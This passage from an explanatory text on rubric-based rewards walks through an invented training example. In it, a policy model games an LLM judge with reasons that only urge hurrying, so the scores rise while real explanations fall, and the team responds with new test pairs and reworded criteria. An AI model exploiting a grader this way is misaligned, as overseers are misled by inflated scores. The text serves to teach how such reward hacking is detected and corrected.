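| 150 | 149 | 46 | 103 |

The judge's verdicts suggest steady progress, but the number of real explanations falls between steps 100 and 150. The newest responses also contain variants that the earlier tests did not cover, such as "because appointments fill up quickly". The tester builds new minimal pairs from these variants, and the author rewords the criterion to exclude reasons that concern only the timing of the visit.

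*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu, a system that makes such changes throughout training, adding new negative rules whenever it detects that the policy has found a way to exploit the rubric. To control a criterion's meaning, its author would have to approve each new rule, and the tester would have to check how the judge reads it.

In the invented example, the judge passes the new pairs, and the team resumes training from step 50. By step 150, almost a quarter of the policy's answers already gave only a reason to hurry.
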